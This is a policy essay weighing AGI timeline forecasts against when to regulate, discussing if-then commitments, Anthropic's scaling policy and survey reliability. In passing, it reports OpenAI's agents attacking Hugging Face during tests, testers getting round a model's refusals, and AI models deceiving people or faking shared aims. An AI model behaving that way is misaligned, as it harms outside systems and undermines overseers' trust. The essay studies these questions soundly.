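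Ord doesn't offer much evidence that the uncertainty will last so long, but another part of his essay helps to explain why it might. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but as they climb, the mist thickens gradually and nobody can say exactly when they have entered it. He thinks it is already debatable whether current AI counts as AGI. If so, legislators who wait for experts to agree that AGI is close may find them still arguing after it has arrived. But gradual change might also give legislators useful warning, just as hikers can rope themselves together when the mist begins to thicken, without agreeing on where the cloud starts.

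Ord's own forecast is for what he calls transformative AI. His examples are AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. A reader of the Forethought essay on the online forum LessWrong objected that these could happen years apart. That matters for regulation because a government would prepare differently for mass unemployment than for a takeover.

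### The reply at its strongest

Put together, the best parts of these arguments support a more modest version of the reply than the one in the opening section:

1. The evidence doesn't tell us when AGI will arrive, and well-informed people disagree by decades.
2. A legislator with no reliable way to tell who is right should give some weight to several of their forecasts, so her probability of AGI within ten years will be well above zero.
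3. Some protections take years to build, and governments can't hurry them much.
4. The uncertainty will probably last until it is too late to begin building them.
5. At least some of these protections are worth their cost at that probability.
6. Therefore, a distant median date is not a good enough reason to put off those protections.

The conclusion is about particular protections because legislators have to check the fifth step separately for each one. The list also shows more clearly where opponents can object. LeCun would reject the second step because he thinks he can tell who is right. Someone who trusts governments to act quickly in a crisis would reject the third, and someone who expects clear warnings would reject the fourth.

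The list does not include the claim that AGI will probably arrive early. Karnofsky's 10 percent estimate left as much as a 90 percent chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2036. Ord thinks it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than a few. Opponents therefore don't answer the reply by showing that AGI is more likely to come late, since the reply's defenders often already believe that.

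The reply isn't an argument for any particular law either. Of the people discussed here, only Bengio argues mainly about legislation and treaties, and even he leaves the details open. A supporter of H.R. 10538 who cites the chance of early AGI still has to explain why a halt in training is the right response. The same chance might be a reason for a small team of government engineers who can test models, or for a law that requires very little until a company reports a dangerous capability.

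### Why uncertainty also favours slow projects

Ord thinks it would be a mistake for people who take the chance of early arrival seriously to plan only for the next few years. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more about the possibility that transformative AI comes soon, when the world will be least prepared. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just preparing for it.

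Ord uses his own books as an example. A new book would take about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. A project that takes years can still be the best choice if it was much better than the alternatives before this discount. Ten years ago, Ord met Allan Dafoe, Russell's 2016 co-author, who was trying to found a field called "AI governance". Ord didn't know what the term meant, but governments now compete for the people who work in the field.

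The same calculation applies to a regulator. If an agency takes five years to become competent, on Ord's numbers AGI has a one in five chance of arriving first. So the case for institutions that take years to build is strongest when AGI might come fairly early but probably won't come immediately. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in two years has no use for a ten-year treaty negotiation, and neither does someone who is certain that it will never arrive.

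Long timelines also affect which laws would be good. Ord says that by 2035 the leading companies and core technologies may be different, and the public may be much angrier about unemployment. He is therefore less keen on approaches that depend on the details of today's world. This partly concedes LeCun's point, because a law designed for the companies and methods of 2026 might be useless by the time it is needed. Ord also worries that people who warn about AI will lose credibility if years pass without a transformation, which is a risk for anyone who argues for a bill by saying that AGI is two years away.

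Some readers thought the Forethought essay gave long timelines too much credit. One commenter agreed with much of it but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, so a five-year project would be too late half the time. The commenter also thinks early arrival would be more dangerous, and easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. Work aimed at the next few years, the commenter added, usually remains useful if AGI takes longer, while work aimed at the distant future is less useful if AGI comes early.

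Another reader replied that acting on short timelines can do harm, because companies such as Anthropic use the prospect of early AGI to justify building it themselves. Forethought's essay *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes the idea that effort achieves more if AGI comes early. If AGI comes later, change will probably be slower after AI research is automated, and people may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour to help manage it.

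The commenters were mainly discussing how people concerned about AI should spend their time, but their point about which work remains useful also applies to legislation. A reporting duty that takes effect in 2027 would help whether AGI came in 2029 or 2045. A treaty that takes until 2036 to negotiate would help only if AGI came in 2045. A legislature that can pass only one soon should probably start with the reporting duty, although a late start would do more harm to the treaty.

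## The case for building capacity now and binding rules later

Some people accept that AGI may arrive within ten years and still oppose restricting its development now. Winter and Bullock (2026) make the fullest case for this position in *Radical Optionality*. Like defenders of the early-tail reply, they think transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and that governments need years to build institutions that can govern it. But because nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how they might cause harm, they expect that detailed rules written today would often be wrong and would be hard to change. They want governments to build the ability to regulate, and to restrict companies only if that becomes clearly necessary.

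Winter and Bullock would still have some binding frontier regulation now. They would make the leading companies report test results and security measures to a federal agency, publish their safety policies, accept audits and protect whistleblowers. They would put off rules that stop a company from building or releasing a model, such as licences and limits on training. The reporting duty would be very light. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months.

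Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers, and Winter and Bullock think governments should accept almost any amount. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of wasting its budget, a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in human history would justify it. That follows only if the help would be large. The same reasoning could also justify hundreds of useless programmes, which would compete for the few people who understand AI well enough to run them.

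### Measures that help on any timeline

Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding which measures to adopt now by asking whether each would be worth having if transformative AI arrived in 2030, in 2050, or through methods quite unlike today's. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their capabilities and forums for international coordination all pass this test. "Aggressive" near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if they are long.

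Including unfamiliar methods in the test answers part of LeCun's complaint that nobody knows the design of the dangerous system. If his world models replaced chatbots, a law about chatbots might be useless. Government engineers who had spent five years testing chatbots would need new tests, but would still have their secure facilities, experience and working relationships with the companies.

The test is less helpful for measures between these extremes. An audit requirement might be useful whenever AGI arrived, but companies would pay for twenty more years of audits if it arrived in 2050 rather than 2030. A legislator still needs some estimate of the chance of early AGI to decide whether those audits are worth having.

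A government that wants to help people who lose their jobs to AI needs a benefit system ready beforehand, and Sarma and colleagues say building one takes years of legislative and administrative work. Governments also need to prepare years ahead to test AI models. According to LawAI, the research institute where Winter and Bullock work, Germany's government decided to set up an AI Security Institute in June 2026, carrying out a commitment from 2024.

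### If-then commitments

Governments that build capacity first still have to decide when to use it. One answer is to set a duty in advance that applies only once AI can do some specified dangerous thing. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) explains how such a rule, known as an if-then commitment, would work. He helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

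Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical, biological and similar weapons. The trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person Karnofsky imagines has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model can do this, its developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user can't extract such advice, and must store the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do these things may not release the model or even keep it.

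Suppose Congress has passed this law and a company has just finished training a model. The company first gives the model a written test in biology and chemistry, which is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon. A model that did worse than people working without AI would probably be far from the trigger, but this one does better. The company then recruits volunteers with no laboratory training and asks them to do harmless tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon. Eight percent succeed with the model's help, compared with 1 percent without it.

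The 8 percent is below the trigger, but better prompting or further training might bring out abilities that the test missed. Congress has therefore left a margin by starting the duties at 5 percent. The company secures the weights and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Outside testers then get round the refusals, so the company may not release the model until it has improved the safeguards and the testers have failed to get round them. Apart from Karnofsky's suggested 10 percent, these figures are invented, but the sequence follows his proposal.

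Karnofsky expected companies to do most of the checking at first. He wanted outside auditors and industry standards to come later, followed by regulation once practice had shown which commitments worked. In September 2024 he thought that regulation might be possible in about two years, but that it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published that December, suggested six capabilities that might serve as triggers.

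People who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who think it will never come can support the same if-then rule. The first group expects the rule to bind soon, and the second expects it to require little beyond testing. But the tests and safeguards have to be ready before the capability arrives. Karnofsky warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities came within a few years, if-then commitments might not be developed enough to contain them.

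### What happened when a trigger came close

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy this way in 2023, and its experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI model has crossed a line. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed little risk of helping novices make such weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky (2026), who now works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy, calls this gap a "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

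Because of the grey zone, an if-then law has to specify who must prove what. If its duties began when a developer couldn't show that the risk was low, they would have begun in May 2025, perhaps for a harmless model. If a regulator first had to show that the risk was high, the duties would not have begun by February 2026, even if the model was dangerous. So legislators who agree on the trigger may still disagree about the law, for much the same reasons they disagree about regulating early.

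Anthropic also struggled to specify safeguards for models several generations away, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own. Karnofsky explains that its leaders thought models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause or something like it, which might last for years. He doesn't think one company should pause while its competitors continue.

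Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted to push companies to work on safeguards and to try out practices that regulators could adopt later. The policy achieved some of this. He believes it made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons. He concluded that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers, partly because past milestones changed policy so little. They also argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what they mean when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They prefer triggers that prompt officials to reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

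The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines triggers that somebody might have written in 2020, such as AI that seems to deceive people or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that companies should pause because AI models have now done all of these things or come close. Another reader could conclude that the triggers were badly chosen, since a model can deceive someone in a test long before it could do so to catastrophic effect.

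However, the milestones that Sarma and colleagues mention, such as AI passing the bar exam, carried no legal consequences, so they are weak evidence against triggers written into law. Anthropic's case is more worrying, because the company had attached a consequence in advance and then removed it. A legislature could do the same, though only by a public vote.

A trigger could also be a harm that has already occurred. In a paper that Transformer discussed in 2024, a group of researchers proposed a blueprint that would match both capabilities and demonstrated harms to possible policy responses. It is easier to agree that a harm has happened than that a model could cause one, but a rule triggered by harm can't protect the first victims.

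### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would defend against catastrophic risks mainly by making society more resilient. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) also makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They argue that drastic measures based on the assumption that superintelligent AI will be hard to control would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

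Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work before they benefit from a new capability. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". But an attacker can use a new capability without reorganising a company, as they both acknowledge in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their case there against restricting AI companies doesn't depend on distant timelines.

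The case rests on the argument that restricting AI models would achieve little. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no such bottleneck. The main techniques are widely known, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so keeping a dangerous model off the market would delay access to its capabilities by only a few months. To delay access for longer, a government would have to restrict open models and perhaps even paid access to closed ones, which would require a licensing system. If someone then found a way to train such models cheaply, a society that had relied on restriction would have few other defences.

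Kapoor and Narayanan would rather help schools, hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, pay people who report such weaknesses, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help even against attackers who don't use AI, so they easily pass the test that Sarma and colleagues propose. There is also a precedent in automated tools that have for years been better than people at finding many software flaws. Anyone could download them, but they became mainly defensive. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, were painful.

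A few months may still be worth having. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they consider a voluntary scheme of this kind a fairly modest intervention. That might be enough time for a software company that can fix a flaw in a week, but not for a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system.

Their larger difficulty is that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly. They say people on both sides support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research, but they have yet to see concrete federal action on any of these. A fair comparison of restriction and resilience should consider how governments would actually carry out each one.

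The 2026 essay is also mostly about people who misuse AI. Two months after it came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped them, but a duty on OpenAI to contain its agents might have too. The argument against controlling which models people can use gives little reason to reject such a duty. It also doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, as a review in the legal journal Jotwell points out.

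### Expecting AGI soon and preferring light rules

Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects much faster progress than Narayanan does. In *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), he guesses that somebody will first build transformative AI, meaning systems that can pursue aims over long periods and learn from experience as people do, between 2029 and 2035. He wouldn't be surprised if such systems came much later, and would be only a little surprised if they came much sooner.

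Ball might let this forecast affect his own plans, but he wants much more confidence before he recommends a policy that could impose large costs on millions of people. He therefore opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He already suspected that AI would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks, but he wasn't sure enough of their timing or nature to support the bill. He promised to change his mind if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and catch their own mistakes. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, he concluded within weeks that they had. A year later he supported SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047 that mainly requires transparency.

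Ball had in effect made an if-then commitment and kept it. His example shows that someone can name the evidence that would change their mind and recognise it when it comes. A legislature would find this harder, because a majority of its members would have to recognise the same evidence.

He is cautious because early rules tend to shape later ones. SB 1047 would have written training computation thresholds into law, which he says were out of date before the veto. Winter and Bullock make a similar complaint about the bill's other threshold, which limited it to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

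Ball favours "no regrets" policies, which would be useful whether or not transformative AI arrives. A reader of his essay objected that waiting has drawbacks too. Ball himself predicts that the politics of AI will become coarser and more populist. If he is right, legislators will become less able to pass wise laws as they learn which laws are wise. This is a serious problem for his approach, since he guesses that transformative AI could be little more than two years away.

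### Rules that expire

Early rules can be hard to undo, but legislators can make them easier to undo by including a sunset or review clause. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless its supporters win a vote in the legislature to renew it. A review clause requires officials to re-examine the law by a certain date, but the law stays in force unless its opponents win a vote to change it.

The European Union's AI Act requires reviews and lets regulators update parts of it, but according to Winter and Bullock, its basic definitions are fixed. The Act regulates AI models rather than the companies that make them, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. Only legislators can fix this problem, even if regulators notice it in a review.

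Sunset clauses are a stronger safeguard against bad rules, but legislatures can renew a law out of habit or fear. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006. Expiry also can't undo all of the harm, because a start-up that closed under a bad rule won't reopen when the rule lapses.

A law might also expire just when people need it. The forecaster in the opening section gave AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in the first five years and a further 15 percent chance in the next five. By her forecast, a five-year law would lapse just before the more dangerous period. Congress could reduce this problem by putting the expiry date on the restrictions but not on the agency that enforces them, so the agency would keep its staff and their knowledge.

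### Whether capacity can stop anything

Critics of delay say that a government might discover that a model is dangerous and have no legal power to stop its release. Winter and Bullock come close to conceding this. They say a developer could probably have legally released a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos without warning anyone, though doing so might have caused significant harm.

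Voluntary commitments don't make up for the absence of binding rules. One reader of Karnofsky's 2026 post wrote that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter, who had defended the original policy, said that the plan always depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely. GovAI is more encouraging, saying that company policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the two American laws consist mainly of transparency requirements, and none of these laws would make a company pause.

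Some of Karnofsky's critics think safety advocates should have asked for limits on training from the start. He replied that he had seen almost no political support for such limits. If he is right, asking for them earlier might not have produced any either.

Winter and Bullock's position is less open to this criticism than a plan to hire experts and wait, because it includes legal authorities among the things governments should build now, according to LawAI's summary. Congress could give an agency the power to block a release but let it use that power only after a model crosses a stated threshold. This would answer the critics of delay, but Congress would have to pass a binding rule now, even if the rule might not affect anybody for years.

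### Whether capacity would grow into control

Opponents of early action worry about this kind of unused power. Once companies report to an agency, it knows who has the most capable models. After testing those models, it has an opinion about each, and a short amendment could then require companies to wait for its approval.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear such a slide, though they are discussing attempts to stop the spread of dangerous models, not testing. They ask supporters of strong intervention where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict researchers from moving between countries. The history they cite is mixed. The American government tried to restrict encryption software and even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions. The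 surveillance powers that developed in response to dynamite terrorism lasted longer.

Flexible laws increase this danger. Winter and Bullock want a regulator to define "frontier model" because it can update a definition faster than a legislature can. But the regulator could use the same power to cover more companies. They consider this worry reasonable, and would limit the agency's authority and keep it answerable to Congress and the White House. They also think the $100 million threshold was probably added to SB 1047 to reassure start-ups, although it made the bill more likely to become outdated as technology changed.

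A legislature could combine the two approaches by letting the regulator change the technical definition but exempting every company below a fixed annual revenue. Start-ups would know that the regulator couldn't cover them without a new law. But if training became as cheap as Kapoor and Narayanan think it might become, a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt too.

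## How much probability forecasters put on the next ten years, and how far to trust it

The early-tail reply depends on the claim that people who expect AGI to come late still give it a substantial chance of coming within ten years. Headlines usually report only the median, which can't confirm or refute this. Some forecasters have published more of their distributions, and these mostly support the claim, though the figures vary enormously and nobody has a long record of getting such forecasts right.

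### What forecasters have said

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. The main question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that respondents had to judge what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. For the full automation of labour, meaning machines able to do every occupation, it gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116.

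AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. The median forecast had moved to 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good records of predicting world events. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median probability for that was 80 percent.

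Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. In late July 2026, their median forecast was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one that has to pass easier tests.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 years to 100. He also breaks Kokotajlo's forecast down by American presidential term. Kokotajlo gives a 28 percent chance that AI will match top human experts during the current term, 35 percent for the next and 13 percent for the one after, for a total of 76 percent by January 2037.

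The table counts a median as distant if it falls in 2040 or later. A row with a dash gives only the median.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median | Early figure | Distant median? | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 | Yes | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 | Yes | Same |
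| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, from Portfolio | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | – | Yes | Same |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024, from Portfolio | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 | – | Yes | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | – | Yes | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
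| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Same | 2047 | – | Yes | Same |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | 2032 | Over 50% by 2036 | No | – |
| Erdil, from Forethought | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | – | Yes | – |
| Ord, 2026, from Forethought | AI that could take over if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the pace of progress | 2038 | About 20% within five years | No | – |
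| Kokotajlo, from Forethought | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 76% by January 2037 | No | – |

The 2023 survey supports the reply, and it is the only forecast in the table that gives both a distant median and a probability for an early date. Its forecast for every task reaches 10 percent after four years and 50 percent after 24, and a smooth curve through those two points gives about 27 percent after ten. Its forecast for every occupation implies that full automation probably won't come this century but has a 10 percent chance of coming by 2037.

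Ord, Kokotajlo and Metaculus users give higher probabilities of early AGI, but their median dates aren't distant, so their forecasts can't show that someone who expects AGI in 2050 should also worry about 2035. The forecasts still matter to a legislator who can't tell which forecaster to believe.

The assumptions in the last column also change what the numbers mean. If the chance that the panel agrees on AGI before 2100 is 80 percent, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person. Quoting 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not therefore makes it sound closer than the panel's answers imply.

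AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. A long, legally required pause in AI training might count as a disruption, in which case they were forecasting what would happen without one. That is the right forecast for deciding whether to regulate, but a law could still change the probability.

### What a median leaves out

Erdil's median is about 20 years away. To see how little this reveals about the next ten, suppose that a forecast follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times that can't be negative but might be very long. On such a curve, AGI is as likely to take less than half the median time as it is to take more than double. The probability that it arrives within t years is

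F(t) = Φ(ln(t / m) / σ)

where m is the median, σ measures how spread out the forecast is, and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve.

A wide forecast might have a median of 20 years and an 80 percent interval from 5 to 80 years. The top of the interval is the 90th percentile, which lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median on a log scale, so σ = ln(80 / 20) / 1.28, or 1.08. The probability within ten years is then Φ(ln(0.5) / 1.08) = Φ(−0.64), or 26 percent.

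If the median stays the same but the interval narrows to between 10 and 40 years, σ falls to 0.54 and the probability within ten years falls to 10 percent. The relative difference is much larger for the first five years, where the probability is 10 percent under the wide forecast and about 0.5 percent under the narrow one.

Published forecasts look more like the wide forecast than the narrow one. Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, and every one has an 80 percent interval at least 50 years wide, compared with 75 years for the wide forecast and 30 for the narrow one. But a wide interval can still leave little probability for the first ten years. An interval from 15 to 90 years would also be 75 years wide, yet the forecast would give less than 10 percent to the first ten. So it's safer to ask forecasters for the probability of AGI within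 ten years than to work it out from the width.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median of 2050 is 24 years away, might think about the next ten years. A curve as spread out as the wide forecast would put 21 percent in that period, and one like the narrow forecast 5 percent. These fall to 17 and 4 percent after allowing for the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees on AGI this century. Neither curve is the panel's own, but the gap between them shows why the median isn't enough to decide whether to prepare now. Opponents who cite it usually assume something like the 4 percent.

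### How the question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the probability that the machines would exist would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half gave the probability that the machines would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. People who are given fixed years tend to make later forecasts, although both sets of answers describe the same probability curve and should agree if people think carefully in probabilities. Sarma and colleagues report that this kind of framing can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

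The gap between tasks and occupations is harder to justify. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to name an occupation they couldn't do. Yet the two medians in the 2024 survey were 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. The forecasts for earlier years differ too. For 2037, the occupation question in the 2023 survey gives a 10 percent chance, while a smooth curve through the answers about tasks gives roughly 35 percent. A legislator could cite the same researchers for either number when discussing the next ten years.

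AI Impacts also had to combine thousands of answers into one curve. Each respondent supplied only three points, so it fitted a curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. The choice of average can greatly change the probability of early arrival. If three researchers give AGI a 1, 1 and 25 percent chance within ten years, the mean is 9 percent and the median is 1 percent. The survey reports means, so its 10 percent by 2027 might reflect a minority who thought very early arrival was likely, rather than a typical researcher who gave it a one in ten chance.

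The mean may still be the right number for policy, for the same reason that Ord gives weight to several experts' forecasts. But a legislator shouldn't describe it as what most researchers believe.

Some respondents dislike the survey's questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted taking part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained that the extinction scenarios didn't make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. Grace replied that it's important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern.

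Loose definitions can produce very early dates. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22.3 percent thought such a system already existed. Another 24.3 percent expected one within two years, and 19.4 percent in three to five years. The poll is small, and its percentages are shares of researchers, so a quarter of them choosing "within two years" doesn't mean that the chance of AGI within two years is a quarter.

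The poll is more useful as a check on the argument that AGI must be distant because it needs new ideas. Of the respondents, 52.4 percent said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66 percent said that it already exists or will within five years, so at least 18 percent gave both answers. Some of them may have been confused, since AGI can't still need a breakthrough if it already exists. Others presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

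### Who answers

Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If researchers who think AGI is close were more likely to reply, the survey's estimates of the chance of early AGI will be too high.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that people's views on AI greatly affected who answered the survey. The invitation describes the topic vaguely, AI Impacts pays people to take part, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Only 10.3 percent said they had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who had hardly thought about the subject, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similarly bad was 5 percent, the same as for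 everyone. This last comparison concerns risk rather than dates, so it doesn't rule out that people with early timelines answered more often.

Most of the gaps that AI Impacts has identified in its sample would tend to make the survey's forecasts later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely as others to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. The survey also probably includes too few people from frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

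Company researchers do seem to think differently from those at universities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from both groups, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But they disagreed about timelines, and those at universities were more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself.

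Neither group clearly deserves more trust. Company researchers can see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does. But they also chose to work on AGI, spend their days with others who did, and often hold shares in companies whose value depends on it. Academics are freer of these pressures, but they may be judging from models that the companies have already replaced. A survey with more company researchers would probably give earlier dates, but nobody knows whether those dates would be more accurate. This is one reason Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

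### The record of past predictions

The longest record of such forecasts is discouraging. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to the mid-twentieth century. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like those that had already failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

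Opponents of early regulation can fairly cite this record against anyone who is sure that AGI will arrive by 2030. But it counts just as much against anyone who is sure that AGI will take until 2045, since that is also a prediction of about twenty years. Most of the predictions were single dates from people who had chosen to publish one, so we can't use them to work out how often AGI fails to arrive when forecasters give it a 10 or 20 percent chance.

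More recent forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake and underestimate progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the friends Karnofsky relied on for his estimate, arranged for professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of math competition problems. They expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13 percent. It was about 50 percent, a level they had not expected until 2025.

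The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error after a tournament it held in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave it 8.6 percent and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI, including this one, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent.

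An event with an 8.6 percent probability should happen about one time in twelve, so the olympiad result alone proves little. Several forecasts missed in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, but they aren't independent tests. The same improvement in language models raised the scores on all of them, so a forecaster who underestimated it would have been wrong on every question.

It is also unclear how relevant these misses are to AGI. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and developers work hard to do well on it, while jobs are messier. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI by how well AI does whole jobs, so its panel could have underestimated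 progress on benchmarks without underestimating the chance of early AGI by nearly as much.

Researchers' forecasts have moved earlier with each survey, which suggests that they have been slow to take in new evidence. Portfolio gives the AI Impacts median date for AI to be able to do every task as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because they would already have made that change. The surveys did not ask the same people each time, and AI Impacts expanded from two venues to six in 2023. But the date moved another five years earlier in 2024, when the venues were the same.

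One earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), compared the answers 49 researchers gave in 2019 with the same researchers' answers from 2016. Their combined median moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could easily be chance. Both sets of answers came before ChatGPT, so a legislator who had looked only at them would have seen no sign that forecasts were about to shorten.

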